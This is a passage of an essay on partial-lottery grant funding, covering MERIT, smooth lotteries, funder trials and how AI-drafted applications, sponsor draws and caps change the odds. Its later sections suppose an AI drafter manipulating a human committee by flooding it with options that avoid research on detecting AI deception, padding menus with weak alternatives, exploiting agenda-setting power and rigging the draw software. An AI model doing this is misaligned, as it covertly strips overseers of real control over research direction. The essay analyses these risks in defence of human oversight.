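Goldberg and colleagues object that a threshold draw can fund a proposal that reviewers agree is worse than one it rejects. They give each proposal a range of plausible quality, which could simply run from its lowest score to its highest. The funder can be sure that one proposal is better than another only when its whole range is higher. They therefore propose that a funder should never support a proposal while rejecting another whose whole range is higher.

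Suppose the invented funder has two slots left for four proposals. Reviewers scored A between 7 and 9, B between 4 and 8, and C and D each between 3 and 5. All four pass a threshold of 3. A threshold draw is equally likely to pick any of the six possible pairs. Three of those pairs leave out A, and each of the three includes C or D. So half the time, the funder rejects A and supports a proposal that every reviewer scored lower than A.

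Their alternative, MERIT, sets each proposal's probability of winning to give the best possible worst-case result across all the rankings that the scores allow. Only B could be better than A, so A must be one of the best two. The other place could belong to B, C or D, so MERIT funds A for certain and gives each of the others a one-in-three chance.

| Proposal | Range of scores | Threshold draw | Two highest averages | MERIT |
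|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 to 9 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 4 to 8 | 50% | 100% | 33% |
| C | 3 to 5 | 50% | 0% | 33% |
| D | 3 to 5 | 50% | 0% | 33% |
| Best two proposals funded, on average, in the worst case | | 1 | 1 | 1.33 |

If the funder chooses A and B but C is really the second best, it has found only one of the best two. With MERIT, it finds 1.33 of the best two on average, whichever of the three is second.

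Many reviewers would still back B, since it might be an 8 and C can't be more than a 5. MERIT doesn't account for this, because it uses only the order of the ranges and not how far they overlap. Goldberg and colleagues accept that this is a limitation if the funder has trustworthy probabilities. They also prove that a funder that fully trusts its statistical model and cares only about expected quality can always do at least as well without a lottery. This weakens one defence of the Swiss method, which uses such a model and then draws lots anyway. Their case for randomness applies when a funder can't put reliable probabilities on its reviewers' mistakes. They think this is common, since models of reviewer error have performed poorly in practice. The proof doesn't cover other reasons for a draw, such as saving time or treating applicants equally.

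Under both MERIT and the Swiss method, a proposal's chance of funding can fall when the funder has money for more grants. With a single slot in the example, only A or B could be the best proposal, so MERIT gives each a 50% chance. With two slots, B's chance falls to 33%. When Goldberg and colleagues applied the Swiss method to real Swiss scores from 2020, raising the number of grants from 89 to 90 cut some proposals' chances from 75% to 52%. A funder can add a rule to MERIT that prevents this, but the rule may weaken MERIT's worst-case guarantee. Applicants might find MERIT hard to follow with or without this rule.

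The choice between the Swiss method and MERIT may matter less than the size of the draw. In the same Swiss data on 353 proposals, the Swiss method would have funded about 99 outright and drawn 7 more from a group of 13, while MERIT would have funded about 100 outright and drawn 6 from 12. The two methods differed much more on data from machine-learning conferences, where the ranges were often wide. In the worst case, MERIT selected up to 19 percentage points more of the top papers than the Swiss method, which is unsurprising because Goldberg and colleagues designed it to do well by that measure. When they simulated reviewers whose errors followed the Swiss model, MERIT did about as well as the Swiss method and no better than a ranking that corrected for strict reviewers.

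### What New Zealand learned

New Zealand's Explorer grants pay NZ$150,000 for health research that might transform a field. Reviewers check whether each anonymous proposal is potentially transformative and workable, and those that pass enter a draw. In a study published in 2020, Liu and colleagues surveyed 325 applicants, of whom 126 replied. Of those who replied, 63% found the lottery acceptable for these grants and 25% did not. For other kinds of grant, 40% favoured using a lottery and 37% were against it.

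Respondents who had won money were more likely to approve. The low response rate also makes the 63% uncertain, since applicants with strong feelings may have been the most willing to answer. Most respondents said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications, which weakens the claim that lotteries save applicants time, at least when the funder still asks for a full proposal.

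A draw also lets researchers test how a grant affects the person who receives it. Researchers who win through peer review may publish more afterwards because of the money, or because they already published a lot. After a fair draw, winners and losers should differ only by luck. Harford compares this with medicine, where doctors prescribed drugs for irregular heartbeats for years before a randomised trial, begun in 1987, showed that the drugs could stop the heart.

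Philip Clarke, a health economist at Oxford, was part of a team that evaluated the New Zealand grants in this way. The randomised comparison covered 88 researchers, so only a large effect on publications or citations could have been distinguished from chance. Stafford (2023) warns that randomised trials of funding may be less practical and more expensive than they first appear. The comparison tests whether money helps researchers who have passed the threshold, but it can't show whether a panel would have picked better winners from the same group. To test that, a funder would need to have a panel choose some winners and a lottery choose others from similar pools, then follow both sets.

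### Who applied to the British Academy

The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) contains the largest set of published figures on who applies. The academy began a threshold draw for its small grants in 2022 and has extended the trial to 2028. Its Fellows check each application against the threshold, and a lottery selects from the roughly 60% that pass. The number of applicants has grown by about 70%, from some 600 per round to more than 1,100 in the latest round the announcement covers.

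The mix of applicants changed too. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage made 13% of applications before the lottery and 19% afterwards, and their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%. For researchers of Black or Black British heritage, the share of applications rose from 3% to 4% and the share of awards from 2% to 3%.

The draw itself probably contributed little to these increases. Both before and after the lottery was introduced, each group's share of awards was a percentage point or two below its share of applications. Most of the change in awards therefore came from a change in who applied. Hetan Shah, the academy's chief executive, similarly told Harford that such researchers had been more willing to apply under the new process. A fair draw can't produce a lasting gap between applications and awards, so if the remaining gap isn't due to rounding or luck, it must come from the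 Fellows' decisions about who passes the threshold.

Other things may have changed between the two periods, and the academy has no comparison group that kept the old system. Still, it is plausible that people who expect a panel to overlook them would apply more often once they know the final choice is random. Awards to researchers outside Oxford, Cambridge and London, or with no institution, rose only from 85% to 87%. The academy also lists several institutions it had rarely or never supported before, including Abertay University and the University of Northampton.

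The academy introduced the draw partly to reduce the burden on assessors, but the growth in applications works against that aim. With 70% more applications, the Fellows must spend 41% less time on each one to keep their total workload the same. The director of the Leverhulme Trust, which helps pay for the grants, says the draw has reduced the burden. The announcement gives no figures for hours, so nobody outside can check how much of the time saved was taken up by the extra applications.

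### Results from other funders

Results from a British funder of environmental science were less encouraging. NERC (2025) compared its "Pushing the Frontiers" scheme, which includes partial randomisation, with earlier schemes and found it hard to tell from the evidence whether the new scheme was more or less biased. Some groups that were probably minorities among potential applicants, including people with disabilities, had worse results under both the old and new schemes. If reviewers choose which proposals enter a draw, the draw does not remove any bias in their choices.

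A German funding line tried holding the lottery before peer review. Luebber and colleagues (2025) compared its results with those of an earlier round that used peer review alone. The lottery round had a larger share of women and a lower estimated economic cost. The saving is easy to believe because fewer people were asked for full proposals. It is less clear why the share of women rose. The draw itself couldn't favour women, so either more of them entered, reviewers treated them differently afterwards, or the difference was luck. Short outlines might attract people who can't spare weeks for a full application, but two rounds are too few to show whether they do.

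The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme supports unconventional research that ordinary panels might find too risky. A jury reads the proposals without the applicants' names and picks some of the winners, and a lottery selects others from the proposals the jury considers worth funding. A funder that wants to learn from the process could compare the two groups a few years later. But the programme introduced the lottery together with anonymous review, so if it funds more junior or lesser-known researchers than other programmes do, hiding their names may explain the result better than the lottery does.

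Australia may be the next place to test a funding lottery. The final report of the Australian Research Council's grants review (2026) records complaints that the council's assessment may be too conservative for highly novel research. The council promises to consider trialling new methods, such as those tested by the Research on Research Institute, a group that studies how funders work and whose experiments include partial randomisation. The council's first new scheme is for high-risk projects. According to its web page on the scheme, *Explore*, grants will be worth A$50,000 to A$400,000 and applications should open in March 2027. The page does not mention a lottery, though the scheme could later use one. The council also plans to give untested schemes less money at first, which would limit the damage if a new method led to poor choices but would make its results slower to interpret.

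### Objections to lotteries

Cousens (2019), a biologist at the University of Melbourne, agrees that grant selection has very little statistical power and expects it to stay that way. But he argues that replacing it with some form of lottery "seriously risks weakening the quality of applications". If a decent proposal has the same chance as an excellent one, applicants have less reason to write an excellent one.

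The threshold partly answers this, since careless proposals never enter the draw. Above the threshold, the incentive to improve a proposal does disappear. Some applicants use the extra weeks to fix a flawed experiment, and science loses if they stop. Others polish sentences and guess what the panel wants to hear, and science probably gains if they stop. Goldberg and colleagues cite theoretical work on how randomness can curb this second, wasteful kind of preparation. The New Zealand survey suggests that most applicants didn't change their effort, though it relies on self-reports and covers only people trying to pass a demanding threshold.

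Defenders of peer review raise a different objection, that expert panels do find the best work. The European Research Council uses such panels to distribute EU money for basic research, and its own evaluations have classed most finished projects as breakthroughs or major advances. But these evaluations cover only funded projects. Without the same information about rejected proposals, nobody can tell whether the panels chose well or whether most serious applicants would have done good work with the money.

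Wang's study of rejected machine-learning papers offers better evidence in favour of reviewers' judgment, because it includes work that they turned down. The runners-up did better than a random draw from the rejected papers, so reviewers' scores contained useful information even below the cut-off. This is an argument against a draw that treats 60% of applications as equal, but a much weaker one against the Swiss method, which would have left only 13 of 353 proposals to chance.

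Applicants worry more about being treated fairly. Several people supported the New Zealand lottery on the condition that the funder first remove ineligible proposals and fund the outstanding ones, which would leave fewer proposals in the draw. Repeated losses could also end the career of a junior researcher on a short contract. If each qualified proposal has a 42% chance, as in the threshold draw above, about one researcher in nine will lose four times in a row.

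Peer review near the funding line can be just as arbitrary, although it gives rejected applicants reasons. They may prefer a decision by chance because losing a draw doesn't reflect badly on their work, but winners may object if a university committee later puts the grant down to luck. Funders can reduce both problems by telling all applicants who passed the threshold that they passed, and by letting those who lost enter the next draw without a new proposal.

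A lottery could also let a funder avoid responsibility, because a panel can blame the draw instead of defending a choice. Partial lotteries preserve some accountability, since reviewers can still give reasons for each proposal that fails the threshold and the funder still has to justify its level. Making the draw open also helps. The Swiss foundation draws pieces of paper from a glass jar in public, and Goldberg and colleagues note that their method needs only one random number, which a funder could easily record for anyone to check.

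### Fair draws and control of the agenda

The people who ran and studied these lotteries counted applicants, awards, citations and reviewing costs to learn whether the lotteries were fair, what they cost and whom they supported. They did not test whether a draw prevents capture of the research agenda, and their measures are poor substitutes for such a test. The British Academy could double the number of institutions it supports while the new winners asked much the same questions as the old ones. A draw might also protect an unusual line of research without changing the ethnic or gender mix of the winners. To detect capture, a funder would have to record the topics of the proposals that entered the draw, those that won and those its panel would have chosen.

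Some findings should apply whether people or AI systems write the proposals. Scores near a funding line will still be noisy, and reputation will still not affect a fair draw. The effect on the number of applications is harder to generalize to AI-written proposals. The British Academy's pool grew by about 70% when each application still took a person some effort to write, whereas an AI system can draft another with almost no human effort.

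## Running a draw when AI systems supply most of the entries

A uniform draw gives every entry the same chance, so on average its winners have the same make-up as the pool. If people wrote a tenth of the entries that reach the draw, they can expect a tenth of the slots. Nobody can influence which qualified entry wins, but drafters and reviewers still influence which entries qualify. For any question,

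chance of funding = chance that someone enters it × chance that it meets the quality threshold × (slots ÷ qualified entries).

The draw equalises only the last factor. If nobody enters a question, the first factor is zero, so the question has no chance of funding. A lottery would not have funded any of the 350 deserving questions that the invented funder's drafter left out.

Suppose that the funder fills 20 slots with a threshold draw. People send 40 entries and AI systems send 400. Reviewers pass 60% of people's entries and 90% of the AI ones, which follow the guidelines more closely. That leaves 24 human entries and 360 AI entries, so people hold

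24 / (24 + 360) = 6.25%

of the tickets and can expect 1.25 of the 20 slots. The chance that no human entry wins at all is

(360/384) × (359/383) × … × (341/365) ≈ 0.27.

People wrote 9% of the original entries, so the threshold reduced their share, but most of the imbalance comes from the number of AI entries. If reviewers passed 90% of people's entries and 60% of the AI ones instead, people would still hold only 13% of the tickets. Reviewers would have to reject 94% of the AI entries for people's 24 entries to make up half of the draw.

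### Growing pools and rising scores

The effort of applying used to keep many people from entering. *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation* (Adda and Ottaviani, 2023) presents a model in which stronger candidates are more likely to find a costly application worthwhile because they are more likely to win. In the simplest version of this idea, people apply only if their chance of winning times the value of the grant exceeds the cost of applying. For a £10,000 grant and an application that takes £1,200 of someone's time, the chance has to be above 12%. If an AI system writes the application for £5, the chance only has to be above one in 2,000.

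Grant applications have increased quickly since ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon, who directs the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), analysed hundreds of thousands of applications to 12 funders and published the results in *Nature*. According to RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, applications rose 17% from 2022 to 2024 and 57% from 2022 to 2025. The increase ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

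Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports that Rees and Wilsdon think AI caused a significant part of this growth, though they write that it is "not yet possible to pinpoint exactly" how AI use affects volume or quality. The European Commission instead attributes the rise in Marie Curie proposals, from 10,360 in 2024 to about 17,000 in 2025, to researchers based outside the EU, according to Science|Business' *“Coin toss” competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded*. Both explanations can be true, since software that writes fluent English and can follow the application forms would help those researchers most. Applications rose a further 26.7% to 21,627 in the 2026 call, according to the European Commission's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2026 receives record number of 21,627 applications* (2026).

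The European Research Council (ERC) had a similar jump in applications. Its latest call for Starting Grants, which help researchers set up their own teams, closed in October 2026 with 7,710 proposals, 60.4% more than the year before, as The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* reports. Wider eligibility explains some of this. Researchers can now apply up to ten years after their doctorates, rather than between two and seven years after, which doubles the window. That change could account for the whole rise if newly eligible researchers applied about 60% as often as those already eligible. But it can't explain the 37% rise between 2024 and 2026 in applications for the ERC's Advanced Grants, which support established researchers.

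Demand was also growing before chatbots became common. Applications to UK Research and Innovation rose by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants it made halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. AI is probably speeding up a trend that scarce money had already started, but none of these figures separates the two effects.

Bulla and Mikula (2026), in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, found that only about 5% of Marie Curie proposals now score below the 70% quality threshold, compared with about 20% in earlier years. In 2025, a draw among proposals that met the threshold would have included roughly 16,000 of the 16,836 eligible proposals, for 1,610 grants.

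Scores have also bunched together near the top. Kamerlin (2026), in *Hypercompetition, score compression and AI co-authorship*, reports that in most panels of the 2025 call a proposal needed 96 or 97 out of 100 to be funded, and that in several panels more than half of the proposals scored at least 89. A postdoctoral researcher in her group scored 96.4 and missed even the reserve list. She points out that only half of the score is for excellence, and part of that covers supervision and training. The other sections require specific but fairly standard information. When she asked Google's Gemini 3 to write one of them for an imaginary applicant to her laboratory, it produced a convincing draft.

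Bulla and Mikula say that the compression "coincides" with the adoption of language models, and their evidence shows no more than that. The social scientist Munger, in *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions*, notes that the scores followed a steady pattern from 2018 to 2024 and broke from it in 2025, which he calls "open-and-shut evidence" that the system has failed. But the applicant pool also changed that year, and new applicants with different training could have moved the scores too.

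Mari Moora, a vice-rector at the University of Tartu and former ERC panel member, told ERR News (*Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies*) that the applications she suspected of being AI-written were dull, poor and short of original ideas. She thinks a good idea in a well-written application still has about the same chance as before. Her experience is a reason not to assume that AI entries will always pass at high rates, but she recognised AI-written applications partly by their faults, so she would have missed any good ones.

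### Judging applicants instead of text

Rees and Wilsdon call bans on AI-written applications impossible to enforce, and Rees adds that detection software produces many false positives. They want funders to put less weight on the written proposal and more on the lead researcher, the team and their past and current work. AI tools would build a profile of each applicant from publications, collaborations, range of methods and career history. Software could then shortlist applicants whose records match the claims in their applications, or look for signs of novelty and likely impact.

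A long research record is much harder to mass-produce than a proposal, so relying on track records would make flooding more difficult. It would also favour people who have already succeeded. Rees and Wilsdon acknowledge that danger and name early-career researchers, less prestigious institutions and emerging fields among those at risk. A funder worried about losing control of its agenda would face a further problem, because a record of past work doesn't show where an applicant's latest question came from.

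AI shortlisting would also give software more influence over what people read. Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026) reports that Rees himself described this danger at a webinar in June. He said that if agents write the proposals and other agents trained on the same material review them, the system will measure "how well agents simulate what funders have previously rewarded". A shortlist based on past careers might not have exactly this fault, but software that predicts a proposal's impact from past winners probably would.

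The Estonian Research Council has discussed having AI rank its applications and leaving the bottom third without expert review. In the invented funder's pool of 440 entries, that third is about 147 entries, and it could include all 40 human ones if the software scored the style of other AI systems higher. Removing a third at random would save the same amount of reading and, on average, keep human entries at 9% of the pool, but it would lose some excellent proposals that a decent ranking would have kept.

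Kolarz (2026), in *The time has come for big changes to improve research funding*, suggests holding the draw even earlier for schemes with exceptional demand. Researchers would sign up, and the funder would invite a random selection of them to apply. Extra drafting would not improve anyone's odds, because the draw would come before anyone wrote a proposal. Kolarz doubts that such measures will be enough while researchers' jobs depend on winning grants.

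### Drawing sponsors first

A funder can apply the same idea to proposals that already exist. An entry's sponsor is the person or organisation that answers for it. Suppose the 24 qualified human entries each have a different sponsor, and the 360 AI entries come from 36 other sponsors with ten each. If the funder draws 20 of the 60 sponsors and funds one entry from each, people will win 40% of the slots on average, instead of the 6.25% they would win if it drew individual entries. The chance that no human entry wins falls from 27% to about two in a million.

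It also removes the reward for sending more entries. *Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding* describes a "Scientist's Dilemma" in which each researcher does best by submitting as many proposals as possible, even though agreeing on a limit would save everyone time and leave them with about the same chances. In an ordinary draw for 20 slots among 60 sponsors with one entry each, every sponsor can expect a third of a slot. If one sponsor sends ten entries and the rest still send one, that sponsor can expect 2.9 slots. If everyone sends ten, each is back to a third of a slot and the reviewers have ten times as much to read. Munger makes a similar point about grant schemes that have visibly become lotteries, where applicants have every reason to submit more applications.

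Sponsors can respond by registering under several names. If each of the 36 AI sponsors registers under two names, people's share falls from 40% to 25%. If each uses ten, it falls back to 6.25%. A public funder would have to check identities and find out which companies share an owner. An employer knows who works for it, but a manager could still register every agent in the team as a separate sponsor unless the rules counted the team as one.

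How the funder counts sponsors is therefore a policy decision with large effects. All 36 AI sponsors might use the same model, whose habits would then influence each of their entries. If the funder counted that model as a single sponsor, people would hold 24 of 25 tickets, or 96%. That share would be too high if the sponsors had given the model very different instructions, but counting them as 36 independent sources of ideas could be just as misleading.

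### Random dictatorship and clones

Voting theory explains why drawing people works better than drawing proposals, and what limits that protection has. Suppose each of the funder's ten committee members names a favourite question, and the funder draws one member and funds that member's choice. Under this rule, called random dictatorship, a question favoured by three of the ten members has a 30% chance of being funded.

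Members can't gain by lying about their favourites. A member who names something other than her favourite gets a question she likes less if the draw picks her, and changes nothing if it picks someone else. Few other rules have this property. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if a voting rule involves no chance, allows any of three or more candidates to win and never rewards lying, then one voter decides every result.

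Gibbard extended the result in 1977 to rules that use chance. *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015) explains that a rule that never rewards lying must be a random mixture of two kinds of simpler rule. One kind looks at only a single voter's preferences, and the other can elect only one of two fixed candidates. If the rule must also never choose a candidate that everyone likes less than some other, it must choose a dictator at random from among the voters. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) notes that the only such rule that treats voters equally gives each the same chance of being chosen.

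Random dictatorship also resists clone entries, the near-identical proposals that raise one idea's chances in an ordinary draw. The economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed independence of clones as a test for voting rules in 1987. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) describes it as the requirement that running many similar alternatives not affect the result. Suppose five questions compete and a drafter replaces one of them with ten slightly different versions. In a uniform draw, that idea's chance rises from 1 in 5 to 10 in 14, or 71%. Under random dictatorship, the three members who liked the original will each name one of the versions, so the idea's total chance stays at 30% and the other questions' chances don't change.

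This protection depends on members having a favourite. Schulze also considers voters who are all indifferent between several options, with chance breaking the tie. If one option is tied with B others and a drafter replaces it with K clones, the chance of each of the others changes by a factor of

(1 + B) / (K + B).

If a proposal competing with four others is entered as six clones instead of once, the chance of each of the other four drops from 20% to 10%. This happens in a threshold draw because it treats all the entries that pass as tied. Clones are therefore most effective in threshold draws, the simplest and most popular kind of funding lottery.

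The usual way to handle ties is to draw a second member to choose among the first member's favourites, then a third if necessary. This still gives nobody a reason to lie. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* proves that every way of handling ties in such a draw gives up some efficiency or some resistance to lying, but the loss would probably be small for a committee choosing research projects.

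The larger drawbacks are practical. If all ten members have different favourites but agree on the second-best question, that question can never win, although it may be the best compromise. Gibbard's theorem also covers only a single choice, while a funder makes many, so a member who expects a colleague to pick the most popular question can name something else and hope to get both. The theorem also applies only if members already know what they want. If all ten ask the same AI system which question is best and adopt its answer, random dictatorship will select that answer.

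Drawing sponsors first is a form of random dictatorship in which sponsors vote for their own proposals. Extra proposals don't help a sponsor, for the same reason that clones don't help a candidate. A sponsor can still gain by registering extra identities, because each one adds a voter and independence of clones covers only duplicate candidates. Any rule that gives every registered voter an equal chance therefore needs someone to check the register for fake voters.

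### Caps, areas, merging and public randomness

A funder that can't or won't draw sponsors first has several other options. The table shows how they would work with the 384 qualified entries and 20 slots, under some extra assumptions explained below.

| Rule | People's expected share of the slots | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| One draw for all entries | 6.25% | Drafters add more entries |
| At most two entries per sponsor | 25% | Sponsors register under more names |
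| Sponsors drawn first | 40% | Sponsors register under more names |
| Separate draws in five areas | About 13% | AI drafters spread their entries evenly |
| Near-duplicates merged | 21% | Drafters disguise copies, or the merging goes too far |
| Publicly verifiable randomness | 6.25% | Drafters fill the pool before the draw |

An entry cap limits the number of proposals from each sponsor. With a cap of two, the AI sponsors would have 72 qualified entries and people would still have 24. With a cap of one, people would have the same 40% share as when the funder draws sponsors first. That cap would also leave reviewers with at most 76 entries to read instead of 440. Sponsors would have to choose one idea, though, and someone with a safe idea and a strange one will often enter the safe one.

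The ERC's 2027 programme limits researchers to one proposal each, and they can try again only if the ERC rejects the first as ineligible, according to the University of South Bohemia's *ERC announces important changes to the 2027 Work Programme*. Applications for Starting Grants still rose by 60%, because a cap on each person's entries doesn't limit how many people apply.

Stricter limits can be hard to introduce. In April 2026 the ERC's president, Maria Leptin, said that some panels had to discuss more than 250 proposals in a week, up from between 50 and 150. The ERC planned to make unsuccessful applicants wait longer before reapplying. It withdrew most of the plan within a fortnight, after more than 1,000 scientists objected that it would hurt good proposals, early-career researchers and poorer institutions (*If the ERC is the victim of its own success*, Times Higher Education). A company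 limiting its own agents would face no such protest, though the teams that run the agents might complain.

Separate draws by area stop a large number of entries in one area from taking slots in another. Suppose the funder holds a draw for four slots in each of five areas, and people's 24 entries are spread almost evenly. AI systems send 150 qualified entries to each of two fashionable areas and 20 to each of the other three. People can expect about 2.5 slots in total, twice as many as in a single draw for all 20 slots. The gain disappears if the AI entries are spread evenly too, and an AI system that knows the rules could arrange this in minutes. Area draws mainly protect the range of subjects, and only if people fix the number of slots in advance.

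Merging near-duplicates gives each idea one ticket. If the 360 AI entries contain only 90 distinct ideas and the 24 human entries are all different, the human share rises to 21%. But it is hard to decide what counts as the same idea. A rule that merges every pair of similar entries could join dozens of different questions in a chain, because the first may resemble the second and the second the third, while the first and third have little in common. A rule that merges only very similar entries is easy to get around by changing the crop, the country or the method. If software does the merging, it can also group an unusual human question with a common AI one, so that the human question loses its own ticket without anyone noticing.

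To limit that damage, the funder could keep every version in the merged group and, if the group wins, let a person choose between them. Reviewers should also know how many people independently proposed an idea, because their agreement is some evidence that the question matters, which fifty versions from one model don't provide.

These rules don't help if someone rigs the draw. In an automated laboratory, the software that runs the lottery may have been written by agents that also write entries. The result alone would rarely reveal cheating. An honest draw leaves people with no slots 27% of the time, so even three such results in a row would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

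*Mechanisms that play a game, not toss a coin* (2023) describes a draw that no single participant controls. Each participant chooses a whole number, and the remainder after dividing the total by the number of options decides the result. Suppose the 384 entries are numbered 0 to 383, and a committee member, an outside critic and an AI sponsor choose 250, 300 and 17. The total is 567, which leaves a remainder of 183 when divided by 384, so entry 183 wins. If even one of the three picks a number from 0 to 383 at random, every entry has the same chance whatever the other two choose.

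That holds only if nobody can see the others' numbers before choosing. The funder should therefore publish the list of entries first, then collect sealed numbers, open them together and penalize anyone who refuses to reveal theirs. To pick 20 winners, it could use the sum of much longer numbers as the starting point for a shuffling program, which anyone could run to check the result. A simpler option is to use the winning numbers from a national lottery held after the list closes. In either case, the funder must publish the program in advance. Otherwise, it could try several and keep the one whose winners it likes.

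### When polished writing nudges scores

In a threshold draw, polishing a proposal that already clears the threshold gains nothing, but just below it, improving one sentence could turn a certain rejection into the same chance as every other entry in the draw. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, show that such jumps are common to existing designs. In their example, eight proposals compete for two awards, and raising one score by one point raises a proposal's chance from zero to one in three. On scores from two machine-learning conferences, changing one review by one point could shift a paper's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points under either the Swiss method or MERIT. The researchers searched for the most disruptive change, so a typical change would have less effect.

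Their remedy is smoothness, a limit on how much chances can change when scores change. A lottery is L-smooth if

total change in all proposals' chances ≤ L × total change in all review scores,

with scores on a scale from 0 to 1. If one reviewer raises one score by 0.1 and L is 0.4, the changes in everyone's chances add up to at most four percentage points.

The method they propose, the Clipped Linear Lottery, gives proposal i the probability

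pᵢ = w × uᵢ + b,

where uᵢ is its average score and w sets how steeply chances rise with scores. The funder chooses b so that the probabilities add up to the number of slots, then treats anything below 0 as a rejection and anything above 1 as a certain award. With r reviewers per proposal, setting w to L × r / 2 guarantees L-smoothness. The 2 is there because any gain for one proposal has to come out of the others' chances.

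Suppose that four proposals with scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 compete for two slots, and that w is 2. Then b is −0.6 and their chances are 0, 20%, 80% and 100%. If better writing raises the second score from 0.4 to 0.5, b becomes −0.7 and the chances become 0, 30%, 70% and 100%. The better writing adds ten percentage points to that proposal's chance but does not decide the outcome. Goldberg and colleagues prove that when funders accept only a small share of proposals, no smooth rule can do much better than theirs in the worst case at selecting high-scoring ones. Unlike existing designs, their method never lowers a proposal's chance when the funder adds a slot.

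The guarantee limits the effect of each change in a score, so it offers little protection when thousands of scores change together. Suppose that the 384 qualified entries all have the same average score from five reviewers, that w is 1 and that there are 20 slots. Each entry has a 5.2% chance, and human entries can expect 1.25 slots in total. If polished writing then adds 0.05 to the score of every AI entry, which is five points on a 100-point scale, each AI entry's chance rises only to 5.5%, but each human entry's chance falls to 0.5%. The expected number of slots for human entries drops to about 0.13, even though the lottery is still 0.4-smooth. The same polish would have changed nothing in a draw with equal chances for every entry above a threshold, if all 384 had already passed it.

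A flatter slope reduces the damage. With w at 0.1, people could still expect about 1.1 slots, but quality would have little effect on the draw. A funder mainly worried about arbitrary decisions on individual proposals has good reason to use a smooth lottery. A funder that expects most of its entries to come from a few AI models, and to be polished in the same way, is better off with a plain draw above a threshold, and better still if it draws sponsors first.

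A funder might also combine the two by letting an entry's chance rise gradually through a band of scores around the threshold and then stay level. Small changes in wording would no longer cause large jumps in an entry's chance, and entries above the band would gain nothing from extra polish. No funder appears to have tried this, and Goldberg and colleagues haven't yet studied how reviewers or applicants respond to smooth lotteries. Within the band, applicants with AI drafters could still pick up every extra point with little effort.

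## Whether choosing from AI-drafted questions is still setting direction

Caps and sponsor draws can stop AI entries from crowding out people's questions, but only while people keep writing questions. Suppose they stop, and AI systems draft all 500 of the invented funder's candidates. The committee reads them, rejects 400 and funds 100. A laboratory could easily end up with this arrangement, because it takes little of people's time and the laboratory can still truthfully say that people approve every project. Whether those people still set its direction is disputed.

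### The argument that selection is a ritual

On one view, choosing from AI-drafted questions is a formality that gives false assurance, even if the committee is careful and the questions are good. Suppose an AI steers a funder away from one subject, such as how to detect deception by AI systems, by submitting 500 good questions about other things. Whichever 100 the committee funds, none of the work will be about deception. Leaving the choice entirely to people doesn't weaken the AI's influence, and they can still cite the 400 rejections as proof that they decide.

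A menu can also steer people by surrounding one option with weak alternatives. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, described in his memoirs how officials leave a leader with only one real option. He joked that the classic example was a choice between nuclear war, present policy and surrender. An AI drafter could do this less obviously by listing a favoured question beside clumsy versions of its rivals.

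Approval may then do harm. A regulator who hears that a human committee approves all the research may look no further, and the committee members may assume that someone else has checked for missing subjects. A funder with no committee would at least know that it had no check. If a project goes wrong, the member who signed for it also takes the blame, despite having had little influence over it.

### The argument that selection is direction

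The opposing view starts from the fact that people have long directed work that others drafted. British ministers rarely write their own bills. Civil servants study the problem, set out options and draft the text, yet few people conclude that civil servants govern the country. The minister sets the aims, can send a paper back, can ask for an option that the officials left out, and answers to Parliament for the result. Similarly, doctoral students often take their first question from a supervisor and still become independent researchers. On this view, where a question came from matters much less than whether the organisation would have done something different if the people in charge had wanted it to.

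Tan (2025), in *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, applies a similar argument to research. Tan sees science as a problem of allocating limited time, attention and money, and thinks that selecting and evaluating will become scientists' main work as AI takes over production. This selection continues throughout a project, as researchers decide which hypotheses to pursue or drop. An AI system might become good at some of these choices, but nobody could hold it accountable for them. AI can also widen the range of ideas that people choose from, so a committee with 500 drafts might find a question that none of its members would have thought of.

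Tan has a stake in this argument, having helped build a website where scientists rate research ideas and say which ones interest them. But the site goes further than the argument requires. It lists ideas from both people and AI systems and lets scientists add their own, so they don't have to rely on AI-written options.

The comparison with ministers is weakest here because ministers also hear from party members, journalists, opponents, lobbyists and rival departments, any of whom can raise a subject that officials left out. Officials also disagree with one another, and some of them leak. A committee that gets its drafts, literature summaries and forecasts from one AI model has none of these sources. Such a committee could meet Heidari and Mohseni's condition, that a named person has real authority to reject a proposal, and still not know what to ask for.

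Both views can therefore be right about different committees. Political scientists have worked out which features of a committee's situation make the difference.

### What a drafter can get past a committee

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models local votes on public spending in the United States. An official called the agenda setter, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget that residents can only accept or refuse. If they refuse, spending goes to a fallback level that the law specifies, which may be last year's budget or nothing.

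Suppose the invented funder has 10 units of spare computing time, and an AI drafter proposes how many to devote to making research agents faster. The funder now devotes 0, the committee wants 4 and the drafter aims for 10. The committee judges each plan by its distance from 4. Refusing a plan leaves the allocation at 0, which is 4 units away, so the committee will accept any plan between 0 and 8. The drafter proposes 7.9 and the committee approves. The committee voted freely and sincerely, but the result is 3.9 units from what it wanted, barely better than refusing. If it could amend the plan, it would change the figure to 4.

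More generally, if the fallback is s, the committee wants c and the drafter wants d, with s below c and c below d, the most that the drafter can get is

the smaller of d and 2c − s.

A worse fallback therefore gives the drafter more power. The table extends the example to other situations. A tie counts as a yes, as in Romer and Rosenthal, so the first figure is 8 instead of 7.9.

| The committee's situation | Most the drafter can get |
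|---|---|
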